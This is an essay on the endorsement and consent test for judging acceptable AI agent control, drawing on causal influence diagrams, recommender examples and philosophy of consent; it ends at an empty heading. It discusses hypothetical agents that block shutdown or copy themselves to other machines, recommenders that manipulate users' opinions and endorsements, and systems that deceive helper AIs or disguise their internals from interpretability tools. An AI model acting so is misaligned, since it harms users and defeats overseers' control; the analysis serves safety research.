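# Principal endorsement and consent as the test of acceptable agent control

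## What control incentives are and what they leave undecided

In AI safety research, the endorsement test is a way of judging whether an artificial agent's control over some part of the world is acceptable. An agent here is a system that chooses its actions to further an objective, and its principal is the person or body it acts for. The principal's attitude is decisive, so control is acceptable if the principal endorses it, would endorse it, or has consented to it.

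Incentive analysis uses a causal model to work out which parts of the world an agent gains by controlling. The analysis is exact and requires no knowledge of the agent's inner workings. But its results can include both control that the agent's principal wants and control that the principal would forbid, so telling them apart requires a test such as the principal's endorsement or consent.

### A recommender drawn as a diagram

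The standard example is a content recommender, a program that picks posts for the user of a website. Its utility, the quantity its choices should maximise on average, is the number of clicks. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), the paper on which most later work builds, Tom Everitt and colleagues write that the designers of such a system would like it to earn clicks by fitting posts to each user's interests, but not by feeding the user polarising material to make their clicks more predictable.

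A causal influence diagram represents this situation as a directed graph without cycles. It has a decision node for what the agent chooses, one or more utility nodes for what the agent maximises, and ordinary nodes for the other relevant variables. An arrow into an ordinary node or a utility node stands for direct causal influence. An arrow from a variable into the decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses.

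In the recommender's diagram, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One node represents the user's original opinions, and another represents the influenced opinions the user holds after seeing the posts. Arrows run from the posts and the original opinions to the influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions, so arrows run from both to clicks.

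The graph doesn't show how far a given post moves a given user. Calculating that requires a structural causal influence model, which adds a function for every node except the decision. Each function determines its node's value from the values of the node's parents and a random term. The decision is set by a policy, a rule that selects a decision for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

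### The instrumental control incentive

An older concept, value of control, covers every variable that an agent would benefit from setting at will. This is too broad because it includes variables the agent cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under this kind of definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to control whether its opponent immediately resigns, even if it had no way to bring that about. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who must decide whether to water his lawn. He would benefit from controlling the weather, but his sprinkler does not affect it.

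The instrumental control incentive keeps only the variables that the agent can in fact influence. An agent has one over a variable when it can gain or lose utility through its own influence on that variable. The formal version applies to models with a single decision $D$. Write $pa_D$ for what the agent observes before choosing, $U$ for total utility and $X$ for the variable in question. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

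$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

The right side is the expected utility when the agent follows its optimal policy, with no intervention on $X$. On the left side, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes that value while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. The comparison therefore isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that goes through $X$.

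Suppose the recommender can show ten political posts or ten apolitical ones, and that political posts leave the user agitated. An agitated user clicks on eight of the ten political posts. A calm user would click on five of the political posts, or on six of the apolitical ones. The optimal policy is therefore to show political posts, which get eight clicks. Let $d$ be the choice to show apolitical posts. Under $d$ the user would have stayed calm, so $X_d$ is "calm" and $U_{X_d}$ is five, the number of clicks that political posts get from a calm user. Because five differs from eight, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

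Everitt and colleagues also interpret the formula by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways. The incentive is present if the first copy affects utility.

If the calm user also clicks on eight political posts, the substitution leaves utility at eight, so the incentive over opinions disappears, although the posts agitate the user exactly as before. The agitation is now a side effect, an influence that is not a means to the agent's utility. Carey (2024), in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a realistic version in which the persuasive videos are the ones the user preferred to click on before any change of preference. Early papers used the term "control incentive". In a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, Everitt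 explained that he and his co-authors added the word "instrumental" to distinguish this kind of control from control as a side effect. He conceded that the absence of the incentive does not guarantee that a variable is safe from the agent's influence.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

Designers must know every function in the model to apply the formula, and they seldom do. The theory is attractive because much of the answer depends only on the arrows in the diagram. *Agent Incentives* proves that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. The variable may itself be the utility node.

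The proof has two parts. If no such path exists, the decision does not affect utility through $X$, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. The other part must show that any graph with such a path has at least one model in which the incentive is present. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had under the choice 0, that 0 passes down the path and utility falls from 1 to 0, so the two sides of the formula differ.

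In the recommender's diagram, the influenced opinions qualify because they lie on the path from posts to clicks, and clicks qualify as the end point. The original opinions do not, since no arrow leads to them from the posts. The designers object only to the incentive over opinions. *Agent Incentives* proposes a redesigned recommender that works from the user's original opinions but deliberately keeps an incentive over (hypothetical) clicks, because that incentive leads the system to deliver content its users want. Everitt and his colleagues took this preference from the designers. The diagram could not have supplied it, because influenced opinions and clicks meet the same condition there.

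Carey stresses that a graph can rule out an incentive for certain but can never establish that one is present, only that the structure is compatible with it. It is an open question how often the incentive is present when the graph is compatible with it. The graph also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains one click in a million by shifting opinions has the same diagram as one that gains half its clicks that way.

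Even a negative result depends on how the modeller draws the agent. Carey's example is a Q-learner, a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the modeller draws the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path to utility. If the modeller draws only the component that picks the highest prediction as the agent, the future state no longer lies on such a path, because the prediction depends only on the present state and the action. The influence on the future state then counts as a side effect, even though the physical system is the same and the influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective.

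### Stones and servers

Better measurement would fix some of these defects, but it would not supply the missing notion of acceptable control. In Go, for example, players capture each other's stones by surrounding them, so a program whose utility is winning will often protect its stones, as its owners want. But if the program also has access to the machines it runs on, it could gain by protecting those too, since it does not win if someone switches it off mid-game. It might block a shutdown command or copy itself elsewhere, which its owners do not want.

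The literature supports both halves of the illustration. Carey and colleagues list a chess program's incentive to capture the opposing queen as a standard example of an incentive, and this is the same sort of control as protecting stones. For the servers, *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper on whether a robot would let a human turn it off, relays Omohundro's argument that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot with almost any objective. A robot that has stopped working cannot, for example, fetch the coffee. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) draws nearly the same contrast. A program that plays the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, while designers may want a learning agent not to take direct control of its reward mechanism.

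The diagram can include two paths from the program's decision to winning, one through the safety of its stones and one through the continued running of its servers. If the modeller includes both, both meet the criterion. But a program that can only output legal moves cannot act on its servers, so a correct diagram for it has no arrow from the decision to the servers. The problem arises for agents whose actions can affect things beyond the board.

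Stones count as part of the task and servers do not because of what the owners had in mind when they set it. But the program's utility is winning, and stones are as much a means to winning as servers are. For example, according to a Future of Life Institute commentary on AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human professionals, gaining territory was not an explicit part of AlphaGo's utility function, and the program gave up the visible lead that human players expect a strong opponent to build.

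Measuring the strength of an incentive would not separate acceptable control from unacceptable control either. The program may gain a great deal from controlling its stones in every game and almost nothing from controlling its servers, which people rarely try to switch off, but the incentive to control the servers is still the one to worry about. Intent, as philosophers and computer scientists have formalised it, also fails to separate the two cases. On one such definition, an agent intends its influence on a variable if some worse policy would have served it just as well had that influence come about anyway. Carey shows that the graphical condition for intent is the same directed path. He also defines a broader impact incentive, which covers side effects and requires only that the decision affect both the variable and utility. Stones and servers both meet this condition.

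In a slightly different version of the story, a tournament organiser asks the owners to make sure that their program survives power cuts, so the owners instruct the program to move to a backup machine when the main one fails. They now want it to protect the servers, at least in this way. Every arrow in the diagram and the size of every effect can stay the same. The principal's attitude has changed, which is why we look to the principal for the missing distinction.

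*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes a way to train agents not to use "delicate" parts of the world as a means to an end. The method assumes that the designers have already decided which parts are delicate.

### The test in its general form

In the simplest version of the endorsement test, an agent's control over $X$ is acceptable if its principal endorses that control. Endorsing it means judging it favourably, whether or not the principal ever says so. The test has no single canonical statement, and this version is closer to a template than to a criterion. Read as a sufficient condition, it permits whatever control the principal endorses and leaves the rest undecided. Changing "if" to "if and only if" would also forbid all control that the principal has not endorsed, which is a severe rule for an agent that affects thousands of variables. Neither reading can be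 applied until someone has specified who endorses, when, with what information, and what exactly the endorsement is about.

Whether control is acceptable can depend entirely on who the principal is. Armstrong and Gorman observe that an amoral social media company might be quite content for its recommender to modify opinions in return for more engagement, while the users would strongly object. The control therefore passes the endorsement test if the company is the principal and fails if the users are. The Go program has a similar ambiguity if one firm owns the program and another owns the servers.

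The time of the endorsement matters because attitudes change. A user might be asked on joining the site or a year later, when the recommender has had time to influence the answer. Endorsement also depends on what the principal knows. An owner who sees only a record of won games might endorse the program, then withdraw the endorsement after reading a log that shows the program copying itself to a stranger's computer.

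Whether a principal endorses control over a variable $X$ usually depends on the manner and direction of the control, although the formula for the incentive contains only $X$. The recommender's users may welcome discovering new interests through its posts but resent a deliberate campaign to change their tastes. Carey adds a case in which designers would want the system to control opinions. Politically motivated authors may be drawing users towards extremism, and the designers may want the recommender to counteract this by suppressing such content. They could penalise the system when opinions move away from a baseline, here the opinions users would have held had they seen only inert posts. The penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions, because the system now gains by keeping them near the baseline. A principal who endorses "control over opinions" without further detail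 has therefore endorsed both this protection and the manipulation that users would resent.

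## Endorsement, approval and consent told apart

Someone who uses a recommender system may judge its influence on her to be good (endorsement), rate one of the posts it recommends highly (approval), or have agreed to the influence beforehand (consent). The endorsement test depends on her judgement or agreement, but designers most often have ratings on record.

Endorsement is a state of mind in which the principal judges something favourably. Approval is a favourable rating of a particular action or output, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer. Consent is an act by which the principal permits something that would otherwise be impermissible. Philosophers call consent a normative power. *Never Merely as a Means*, an article on Kant's ethics, explains such a power as an ability to bring about a normative change, such as creating a permission. The power has no effect until someone uses it,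 so a user does not consent just by being pleased.

Suppose a recommender gradually replaces a user's political posts with posts about gardening, because gardeners click more reliably. A year later she has an allotment and is delighted. She endorses the outcome, but nobody asked her and she never permitted it. Whether her delight could count as consent after the fact is a separate question, complicated by the recommender's part in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a similar hypothetical case in medicine, where patients refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. Their refusal still stands under the usual rules.

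Her brother lets the same site show him columns by writers he disagrees with, in return for a cheaper subscription. He finds the columns tiresome and thinks the scheme does him no good, so he has consented to an influence he does not endorse. Because he consented, he can't complain that the site acted without his permission, but any other complaints still stand. David Enoch (2017) makes a similar point about boxing in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong may deny that a boxer's consent makes it permissible to punch him, yet still think the punch is less seriously wrong than it would be without consent.

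Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about a local referendum and gives the answer top marks for clarity and accuracy. She doesn't know that the system picked it from several equally accurate drafts because it was the most likely to move her towards voting no. She approves of the text but has not judged the system's control over her vote. Her rating is therefore weak evidence of endorsement and no evidence of consent, which matters for any system that learns from ratings.

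Unlike an endorsement test, a consent test also can't be applied until someone has decided which influences require permission, because people need permission only for what would otherwise be wrong. The encyclopedia compares a testicular examination with a doctor's careful look, from across the desk, at a mole on a patient's cheek. Both aim to detect cancer, but the examination plainly needs consent and the look may not. Some influence on opinion resembles the look, as when a bookshop puts a good history of the war in its window. The causal diagram doesn't show which influences need permission.

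### The outcome, the means and the incentive

Even a clear "yes" can apply to the outcome, the means or the incentive. In the recommender's diagram, the outcome is the value that the user's influenced opinions take. The means are how the posts produce that value. The incentive is the recommender's prospect of gaining clicks through that influence. The gardener might be happy with her new interest, unhappy that the site hid her friends' posts to encourage it, and unhappier still that the site stood to gain from changing her at all.

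Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* describes the users' complaint as an objection to the incentive itself. Users can object to an incentive even if they like its effects, because it will still be there when circumstances change. A client whose financial adviser works on commission may get the right fund this year and still worry that a worse fund may pay the adviser more next year. The recommender promoted gardening because gardeners click. If conspiracy theorists clicked more, the same incentive would lead it to promote conspiracy theories. Endorsing the incentive therefore goes further than endorsing one outcome, since it means accepting whatever the agent will do because of that incentive.

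A user can also dislike the outcome when the incentive is gone. For example, one commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post imagines a site where every available post changes people's opinions. The owners of the Go program in the earlier example endorse its incentive to survive a power cut, but they would object if it survived by copying itself to a stranger's computer.

### Valid consent to influence on one's opinions

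Medical ethics has the most developed account of when consent is valid, meaning that it gives permission. According to the encyclopedia, a person consents to someone doing something to her "under a certain description". She must be informed, act voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. Bioethicists developed these conditions for treatment and medical research, and each is harder to apply to an influence on a person's opinions.

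Consent covers only what was described. A patient who agrees to an examination for cancer has not agreed to the same touching for some other purpose. A user who agrees to "personalised content" has agreed to a feed that fits her interests, but probably not to one that changes them. For her consent to cover such changes, the description would have to mention them, perhaps saying what would change and in which direction. But almost anything a person reads slightly changes some opinion, so the description cannot list every effect and has to be limited to those that would matter to her decision.

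Even in medicine, there is disagreement about what a person must know to consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that she must understand what she is authorising. Bromwich and Millum (2013) separate this requirement from the duty to disclose. They argue that disclosure mainly serves to prevent illegitimate control over her decision, which they class as a kind of fraud. On their view, consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything she ought to have been told. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further, denying that ignorance or false belief compromises the autonomy of a person's decisions. If he is right, an ignorant user may still choose autonomously, but that would not excuse a recommender's operator for hiding facts that would have made her refuse.

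Opinions add a difficulty, because telling someone how she is likely to be influenced can interfere with the influence. A reader who learns that an article will probably make her more sympathetic to a tax may read it warily, and the prediction then fails. She also cannot always understand the change in advance, because fully understanding why an argument will persuade her comes close to being persuaded already. She can know the topic, the likely direction of the change and who gains from it, and it seems reasonable to accept that as enough.

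Threats are the clearest case of involuntary consent. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024), Enoch gives the example of a man who agrees to pay because another man will otherwise beat him up. Websites seldom threaten users, and more often require them to accept the feed in order to use a service that all their friends use. This does not obviously invalidate a user's consent, since people accept unwelcome terms all the time to get something they want. A subtler worry is that consent may rest on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the few options they have. Enoch discusses these in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), which starts from the idea that consent is extremely important but also often suspicious. A user who has only ever seen feeds that shape opinion may agree to another because she has stopped wanting anything else.

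Ordinary people seem to require less than this for valid consent. *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, a talk abstract from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, reports a series of studies in which people counted consent as valid if the person was capable of autonomous decisions, even when she did not make the decision in question rationally or authentically. The speaker concludes that the findings weaken doubts about the consent of people who have been nudged. That conclusion does not readily extend to a system that tests thousands of messages on a person to get her agreement.

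Competence usually means being able to make the decision at hand. A child or a very drunk adult may be unable to, and for patients the decision then passes to an advance directive or a proxy. Influence on opinions can also damage this ability. For example, a feed that leads its user to distrust every other source leaves her less able to judge the feed. This matters for her right to withdraw consent. In medicine, a patient who has agreed several times may still change her mind, and the doctors must then stop. In the short post *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar says that much of respecting the wishes of someone over whom one has great power means leaving that person room for recourse and second thoughts. The user of a recommender can leave the site, but she keeps the opinions it influenced, which may include the belief that she had no reason to leave.

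### Consent that nobody gave

No site can ask its users about every post, so a designer may appeal to hypothetical consent and claim that users would have agreed. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended two principles of justice on the ground that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would agree to them. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

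Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw the hand in, but another refuses because he knows he is about to win. The second player would certainly have accepted a rule for throwing in such hands before the game, but he did not in fact accept one, so he is not bound by it. Saying that he would have agreed only makes the point that the rule is fair and sensible, which one can say directly. Dworkin also imagines owning a painting whose value he does not know. He would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable, and it would be absurd for a court to make him sell it at the old price on Wednesday. Similarly, if a user would have accepted a tailored feed when she thought it merely sorted posts by topic, that does not bind her once she learns that it influences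 her opinions.

Enoch presents the core of the poker argument as a series of linked steps. Suppose a site hides betting advertisements from a recovering gambler without asking him.

1. The site may hide the advertisements because he would have consented.
2. He would have consented because he wants to stay away from gambling.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
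4. So the site may hide the advertisements because he wants to stay away from gambling.
5. So his hypothetical consent does no work in the justification.

Enoch accepts the chain as far as the fourth step and rejects the fifth. He draws an analogy with solubility in water, which depends on a substance's physical structure but may still best explain a biological fact if several structures would have made the substance soluble and had the same effect. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a blood transfusion out of fear of death, blind obedience to doctors or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whatever her reason would have been, then what matters is that she would have agreed. Enoch thinks this reply works well for conditions such as "if she had been conscious" or "if she had known". It works less well for "if she had been rational", because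 applying that condition already requires a judgment about what good reasons there are. A designer who says that users would agree if they were rational is mainly telling us what the designer thinks is reasonable.

The reply leaves open why hypothetical consent should matter. To address this, Enoch asks what actual consent is for. Two unconscious patients need blood. One is a committed Christian Scientist who would refuse it on religious grounds, and the other would refuse only because needles terrify him. Enoch finds it worse to treat the believer, because she identifies with her refusal, while the other patient may well want to be rid of his fear. In such cases, consent protects people from alienation, which is having to live against commitments central to who they are. Hypothetical consent can also serve this purpose, provided the imagined conditions reveal those commitments.

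Actual consent also protects sovereignty, a person's right to make the final decision on certain matters. In Enoch's example, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she is concerned about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the decision is his because it is his dinner. What he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant, and for this purpose he agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent is no consent.

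A person's opinions seem to be at least as much her own business as her salt is. John Stuart Mill, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a person is sovereign over her mind as well as her body. If so, a prediction that a user would agree cannot override her actual refusal to let a system shape her opinions. The case is less clear when she has expressed no view. Dworkin himself allows that hypothetical consent helps to justify giving a transfusion to an unconscious man, who loses nothing by not being consulted if he would have said yes. But a website's user is awake and easy to reach. Enoch relays Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Correctly predicting that he would say yes doesn't entitle you to take the book.

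For small matters this may be too strict. Most people would think it fine to tap a sleeping passenger at the last stop, assuming she would want it, and it would be just as fussy to require signed consent before a site reorders someone's holiday photographs. Prediction is harder when a person's likely answer departs from what she stands for. Enoch considers a Christian Scientist who would give in and ask for a blood transfusion if he were awake and facing death, and admits that he does not know what the doctors should do if this man arrives unconscious. A recommender that predicts consent from clicks in effect puts the choices people make in weak moments ahead of what they stand for, since clicks record what people did and not whether they were glad to be doing it.

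### Proposals that consult the user

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, want recommenders to take account of this difference. A meta-preference is a preference about another preference. Two people may enjoy the same film, for example, but one is glad to enjoy it and the other considers it a guilty pleasure and wishes she didn't. People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about what changes their tastes, and generally welcome self-development but object to manipulation. Ashton and Franklin think manipulation can occur even when the person knows about it and understands how it works.

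Ashton and Franklin argue that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", because some users like the changes that a recommender causes. Causal methods include the redesigned recommender of Everitt and colleagues and the approach in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which penalises changes outside a "safe" region. That region might consist of the changes users would undergo without interference. A system that discouraged every change it caused could keep the man who wants to like mushrooms from acquiring the taste.

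Ashton and Franklin suggest "preference-change consent". Before serving an item, the recommender would tell the user how it expects the item to change her preferences and ask whether she is comfortable with that. Their rough precedent is film classification, which warns viewers about content before they watch. The system could also show a user what it has inferred about her, for example a taste for musicals from the 1970s, and let her disown it. The paper is short and reports no experiment. Its proposal needs reliable forecasts of how items change people. Carroll and colleagues, whose work the paper criticises, may help here because they trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would respond to new recommenders. Their evidence comes from simulations. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could instead set out to change users' meta-preferences, meaning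 their preferences about their own preferences.

The proposal also conflates consent with endorsement, which the earlier cases keep separate. Ashton and Franklin present asking as a way to respect a user's meta-preferences, but someone with a guilty pleasure may well press "yes" and so consent to a change that she does not, on reflection, endorse. A system that consulted both her answer and her meta-preferences would need a rule for when they conflict, and the paper doesn't provide one. Ashton and Franklin later made a broader criticism with Zhi-Xuan and Carroll. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, a problem that adding another layer of preferences might not solve.

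Consent has had little explicit attention in alignment research. The Alignment Forum's index page on the subject, JenniferRM's *Consent*, lists only three posts, though such indexes are rarely complete. One idea in this literature is a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that it has its owner's informed consent, meaning that she wants something done and understands what will follow. Asking before every arm movement would make the robot useless, so it infers consent from context and demands more certainty when more is at stake. An owner who sends it out for bananas has agreed to the trip and its ordinary consequences, but not to a route the robot chose because walking that way would set off an economic collapse.

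This would rule out many unpleasant surprises, including changes to the owner's opinions that she did not expect. But the robot can only tell whether she is informed by working out what she believes, and whether she consents by working out what she wants. A robot that tries to learn her values and act on them directly faces much the same problems.

### Whose endorsement counts

When a company and its users disagree about opinion-shaping, as in Armstrong and Gorman's example, the company's view tends to prevail. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong and Gorman wrote with Ashton and Franklin, observes that commercial recommenders serve the platform's interest and so aim at behaviour such as clicking, buying and staying on the site. The industry has largely abandoned systems that use people's own ratings, because those ratings predict behaviour less well.

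Endorsement gives no reason to prefer one party's judgement to the other's. Consent is a better basis for choosing between them, because it belongs to the person to whom something is done. A company can permit an agent to use its servers or risk its money. It can also endorse a change in its users' opinions, but it can't consent to that change for them, just as a hospital can't consent to an operation for a patient who is awake and competent. The users' authority has limits too. A patient who refuses to wait in line for an organ doesn't gain a right to the next one by demanding it, however autonomous the demand.

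The person to ask depends on the variable, and one action may involve several such people. Armstrong and Gorman describe game software that matches a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive item, so that the new player will lose, attribute the defeat to the item and buy it. Even if the new player had agreed to this treatment, the stronger player has not agreed to serve as an advertisement. Similarly, a man who willingly lets his feed make him hostile to his neighbours' religion can permit the effect on himself, but he cannot consent for the neighbours. Refusal also has limits, since the medical rule against treating people without consent makes an exception when third parties are in grave danger.

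An agent could ask permission from everyone its action affects. This might work for a household, but an action that alters the whole future would need permission from everybody, including people who do not yet exist. Kumar lists children, animals and future generations among those whose wishes are hard to respect because others hold so much power over them. His best guess is that respecting them involves continuing dialogue and an inclusive community, but he says he has no complete answer. A proxy can speak for a child and, with less confidence, for an animal, but people not yet born have no wishes to report. An agent whose actions affect them needs another standard that its principal's endorsement cannot waive, such as a limit on the harm it may do.

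## The regress when the agent can shape the endorsement

An agent that can ask its principal a question can usually influence the answer. The gardener in the earlier example was delighted with her allotment a year after the recommender began steering her towards it, and the steering helped cause that delight. If her delight makes the steering acceptable, we can also ask whether the recommender's influence on her delight was acceptable. Under the endorsement test, the only way to answer this is to consult her again.

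The argument has five steps:

1. An agent's control over something is acceptable only if its principal endorses that control.
2. The agent can influence whether the principal endorses it.
3. Influence on the principal's endorsement is itself a form of control.
4. So the agent's influence on the endorsement is acceptable only if the principal endorses that influence.
5. The agent can influence this further endorsement too, so steps 3 and 4 apply again, and so on without end.

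This is the endorsement regress. When the agent can shape every endorsement, each one needs a further endorsement of how it came about.

Step 1 assumes that endorsement is necessary for acceptable control. If endorsement is only sufficient, the regress never starts, but the test is no safer, because an agent that manufactures an endorsement meets the condition for acceptable control and nothing else in the test could count against it.

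Step 5 doesn't require an endless series of opinions for the agent to work on, because one influence can affect every level at once. If a feed has taught a user to trust it, she likes the posts, approves of how she came to like them, and would approve at every further level if asked. The regress stops if it reaches a judgement that the agent can't change. For example, someone may have believed for decades that nobody should change her views by hiding evidence from her. If a recommender can't change that belief, it can't get her to endorse this method. How far the regress goes therefore depends on how persuasive the agent is.

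### Rewarding the agent for endorsement

Designers might try to enforce the test by rewarding the recommender when its user endorses what it did. Her endorsement then lies on a path from the posts to utility, so it meets the condition in *Agent Incentives* for an instrumental control incentive. The recommender can earn her endorsement by doing things she has reason to welcome, or by changing her standards until she welcomes what it does. The graphical condition holds in both cases, so it does not distinguish acceptable control from unacceptable control, which is the problem the endorsement test was meant to solve.

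In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues find the same structure wherever people train a system on human ratings. A person has to see the system's behaviour before rating it, so the behaviour can affect the person, and the system benefits if this raises the rating. This holds even for a single exchange, though longer exchanges give the system more opportunity to influence the person.

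Ward and his colleagues consider giving the person a second AI system that points out errors and warns of manipulation. This helper may make deception harder, but the person's preferences stay on the path from behaviour to feedback, and the first system now has an incentive to deceive the helper as well. If the person instead uses tools that interpret the first system's internal workings, that system has an incentive to disguise those workings. The graph shows only that these incentives are possible, and the researchers say it is unclear whether current recommenders are manipulative.

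A small calculation shows how the incentive can defeat the designers' purpose. Suppose a recommender can leave a reader's interests alone or draw her into following celebrity trials. A year later the site asks whether she is glad of the change. The recommender gets 10 if she endorses its influence, minus 5 if she does not, and 1 for leaving her alone. If $p$ is the chance that she endorses the influence, then influencing her is worth

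$$10p - 5(1-p) = 15p - 5.$$

With a 0.2 chance of endorsement, this comes to minus 2. Leaving her alone is worth 1, so the recommender abstains, as the designers hoped. It would abstain whenever that chance was below 0.4.

Now suppose the recommender can also mix in articles about how much law people learn from the trials, along with cheerful posts by people who follow them. If this campaign raises the chance of endorsement to 0.9, influencing her is worth 8.5, so the recommender acts. The campaign doesn't change how good a use of her evenings the trials are. By the formula for the instrumental control incentive, the recommender has an incentive to control her endorsement, because if we keep its actual choice but substitute the endorsement she would have given without the campaign, its expected utility falls from 8.5 to minus 2.

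A heavier penalty deters a recommender that is poor at persuasion, but it gives a skilled one more reason to make sure of endorsement. With a penalty of 80 in place of 5, a 0.9 chance of endorsement makes the influence worth exactly 1, so the recommender no longer gains by acting. But a recommender that can raise the chance to 0.99 expects 9.1 and acts anyway. For a general penalty $k$ and chance of endorsement $p$, the influence is worth $(10+k)p - k$, so a higher penalty makes every further gain in $p$ more valuable.

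The recommender might also ask its question just after she sees a post she loves. That would change her recorded answer but not her judgement. The designers could correct for this by asking at random times or hiring an independent interviewer. The campaign is harder to correct for because it changes her judgement, and even a perfect survey would record the changed judgement.

### Endless questions, self-ratifying influence and rival endorsements

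The endorsement regress is a problem because each verdict depends on the next. We cannot call the gardener's endorsement good enough until we know whether the influence on it was acceptable, and to know that we need another endorsement, about which we must ask the same question. An endless series without this dependence can be harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, and true that this is true, and so on, but the rain does not depend on the later items in the series.

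An influence can also produce its own endorsement, and then the regress of questions may end quickly. Suppose someone shows the reader the recommender's plan for its campaign, and she says she is grateful for the plan too, since it led her to something she loves. She has now endorsed the change, the campaign and her own reaction to the campaign. But the campaign would have produced the same reply even if the trials had been ruining her life, so her reply can't test whether the influence was good for her. Limiting the number of questions would not help, because she answers yes to all of them.

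Even without any campaign by the agent to win endorsement, a person can come to endorse whichever of two influences the agent chooses. Suppose a recommender could interest a student with no settled hobbies in either chess or choral singing, presenting both honestly. After a year of either one, she would be glad of it and think the other a waste of time. The endorsement test permits both influences, so it can't determine which the recommender should choose. Asking her beforehand doesn't help because she has no view yet, and the recommender will decide on some other basis, perhaps which hobby brings more clicks. A ban on manipulation would deal with many influences that produce their own endorsement, but it would not solve this problem.

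### Higher-order desires

The idea that a person's endorsement can settle which of her desires count is older than recommender systems. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, used it to explain what makes a desire truly someone's own. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to refrain from taking it. He takes the drug, but wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire about which desire should lead to action. By forming it, the addict makes one of his desires more fully his own and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for someone who has no second-order volitions and simply follows whichever desire is strongest.

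One may then ask whether the addict wants his second-order volition, and whether he wants to want that. Frankfurt accepts that the series has no theoretical limit and that only "common sense and, perhaps, a saving fatigue" stops a person from continuing it. But he denies that stopping must be arbitrary. Someone may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt thinks this decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because the person has decided that no further question about it remains.

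Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special authority. A person could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton is to his cravings. Watson thinks a decisive commitment is arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If it means something more, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, explains why a desire has special authority.

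A further difficulty for the endorsement test is that an agent could produce the decisiveness. After a good enough campaign, the reader may follow her trials without reservation and see no further question to ask. Frankfurt's willing addict is in a similar position. He is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded, so Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, though his will is not free. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately made this man an addict, and suggests that both may then be fully responsible for the man's taking the drug.

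So even on Frankfurt's account, the addict's embrace of his desire doesn't absolve the person who gave it to him. Likewise, the reader's endorsement may show that the interest in trials is now her own, but it leaves open whether the recommender was entitled to produce it. Frankfurt's theory is about ownership and responsibility, and it could be entirely right about both without showing that endorsement is an adequate test of what an agent may do to its principal.

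Watson's own account distinguishes valuing something from merely desiring it. A person's values are roughly the principles and ends she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She cannot reject all of them at once, because she can reject some only from the standpoint of others. This helps somewhat with the regress, since she can use the values that the agent has not touched to judge its influence on the rest. For example, a reader who cares about fair trials may, on reflection, dislike a feed that turned defendants into entertainment for her. Watson also notices that a desire can influence a person's evaluations for as long as it lasts, so that she later regrets the judgement. Waiting for a cool moment guards against this temporary effect but not against a lasting change. An agent that had reshaped all her values would leave her with no standpoint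 from which to object.

### How the endorsement came about

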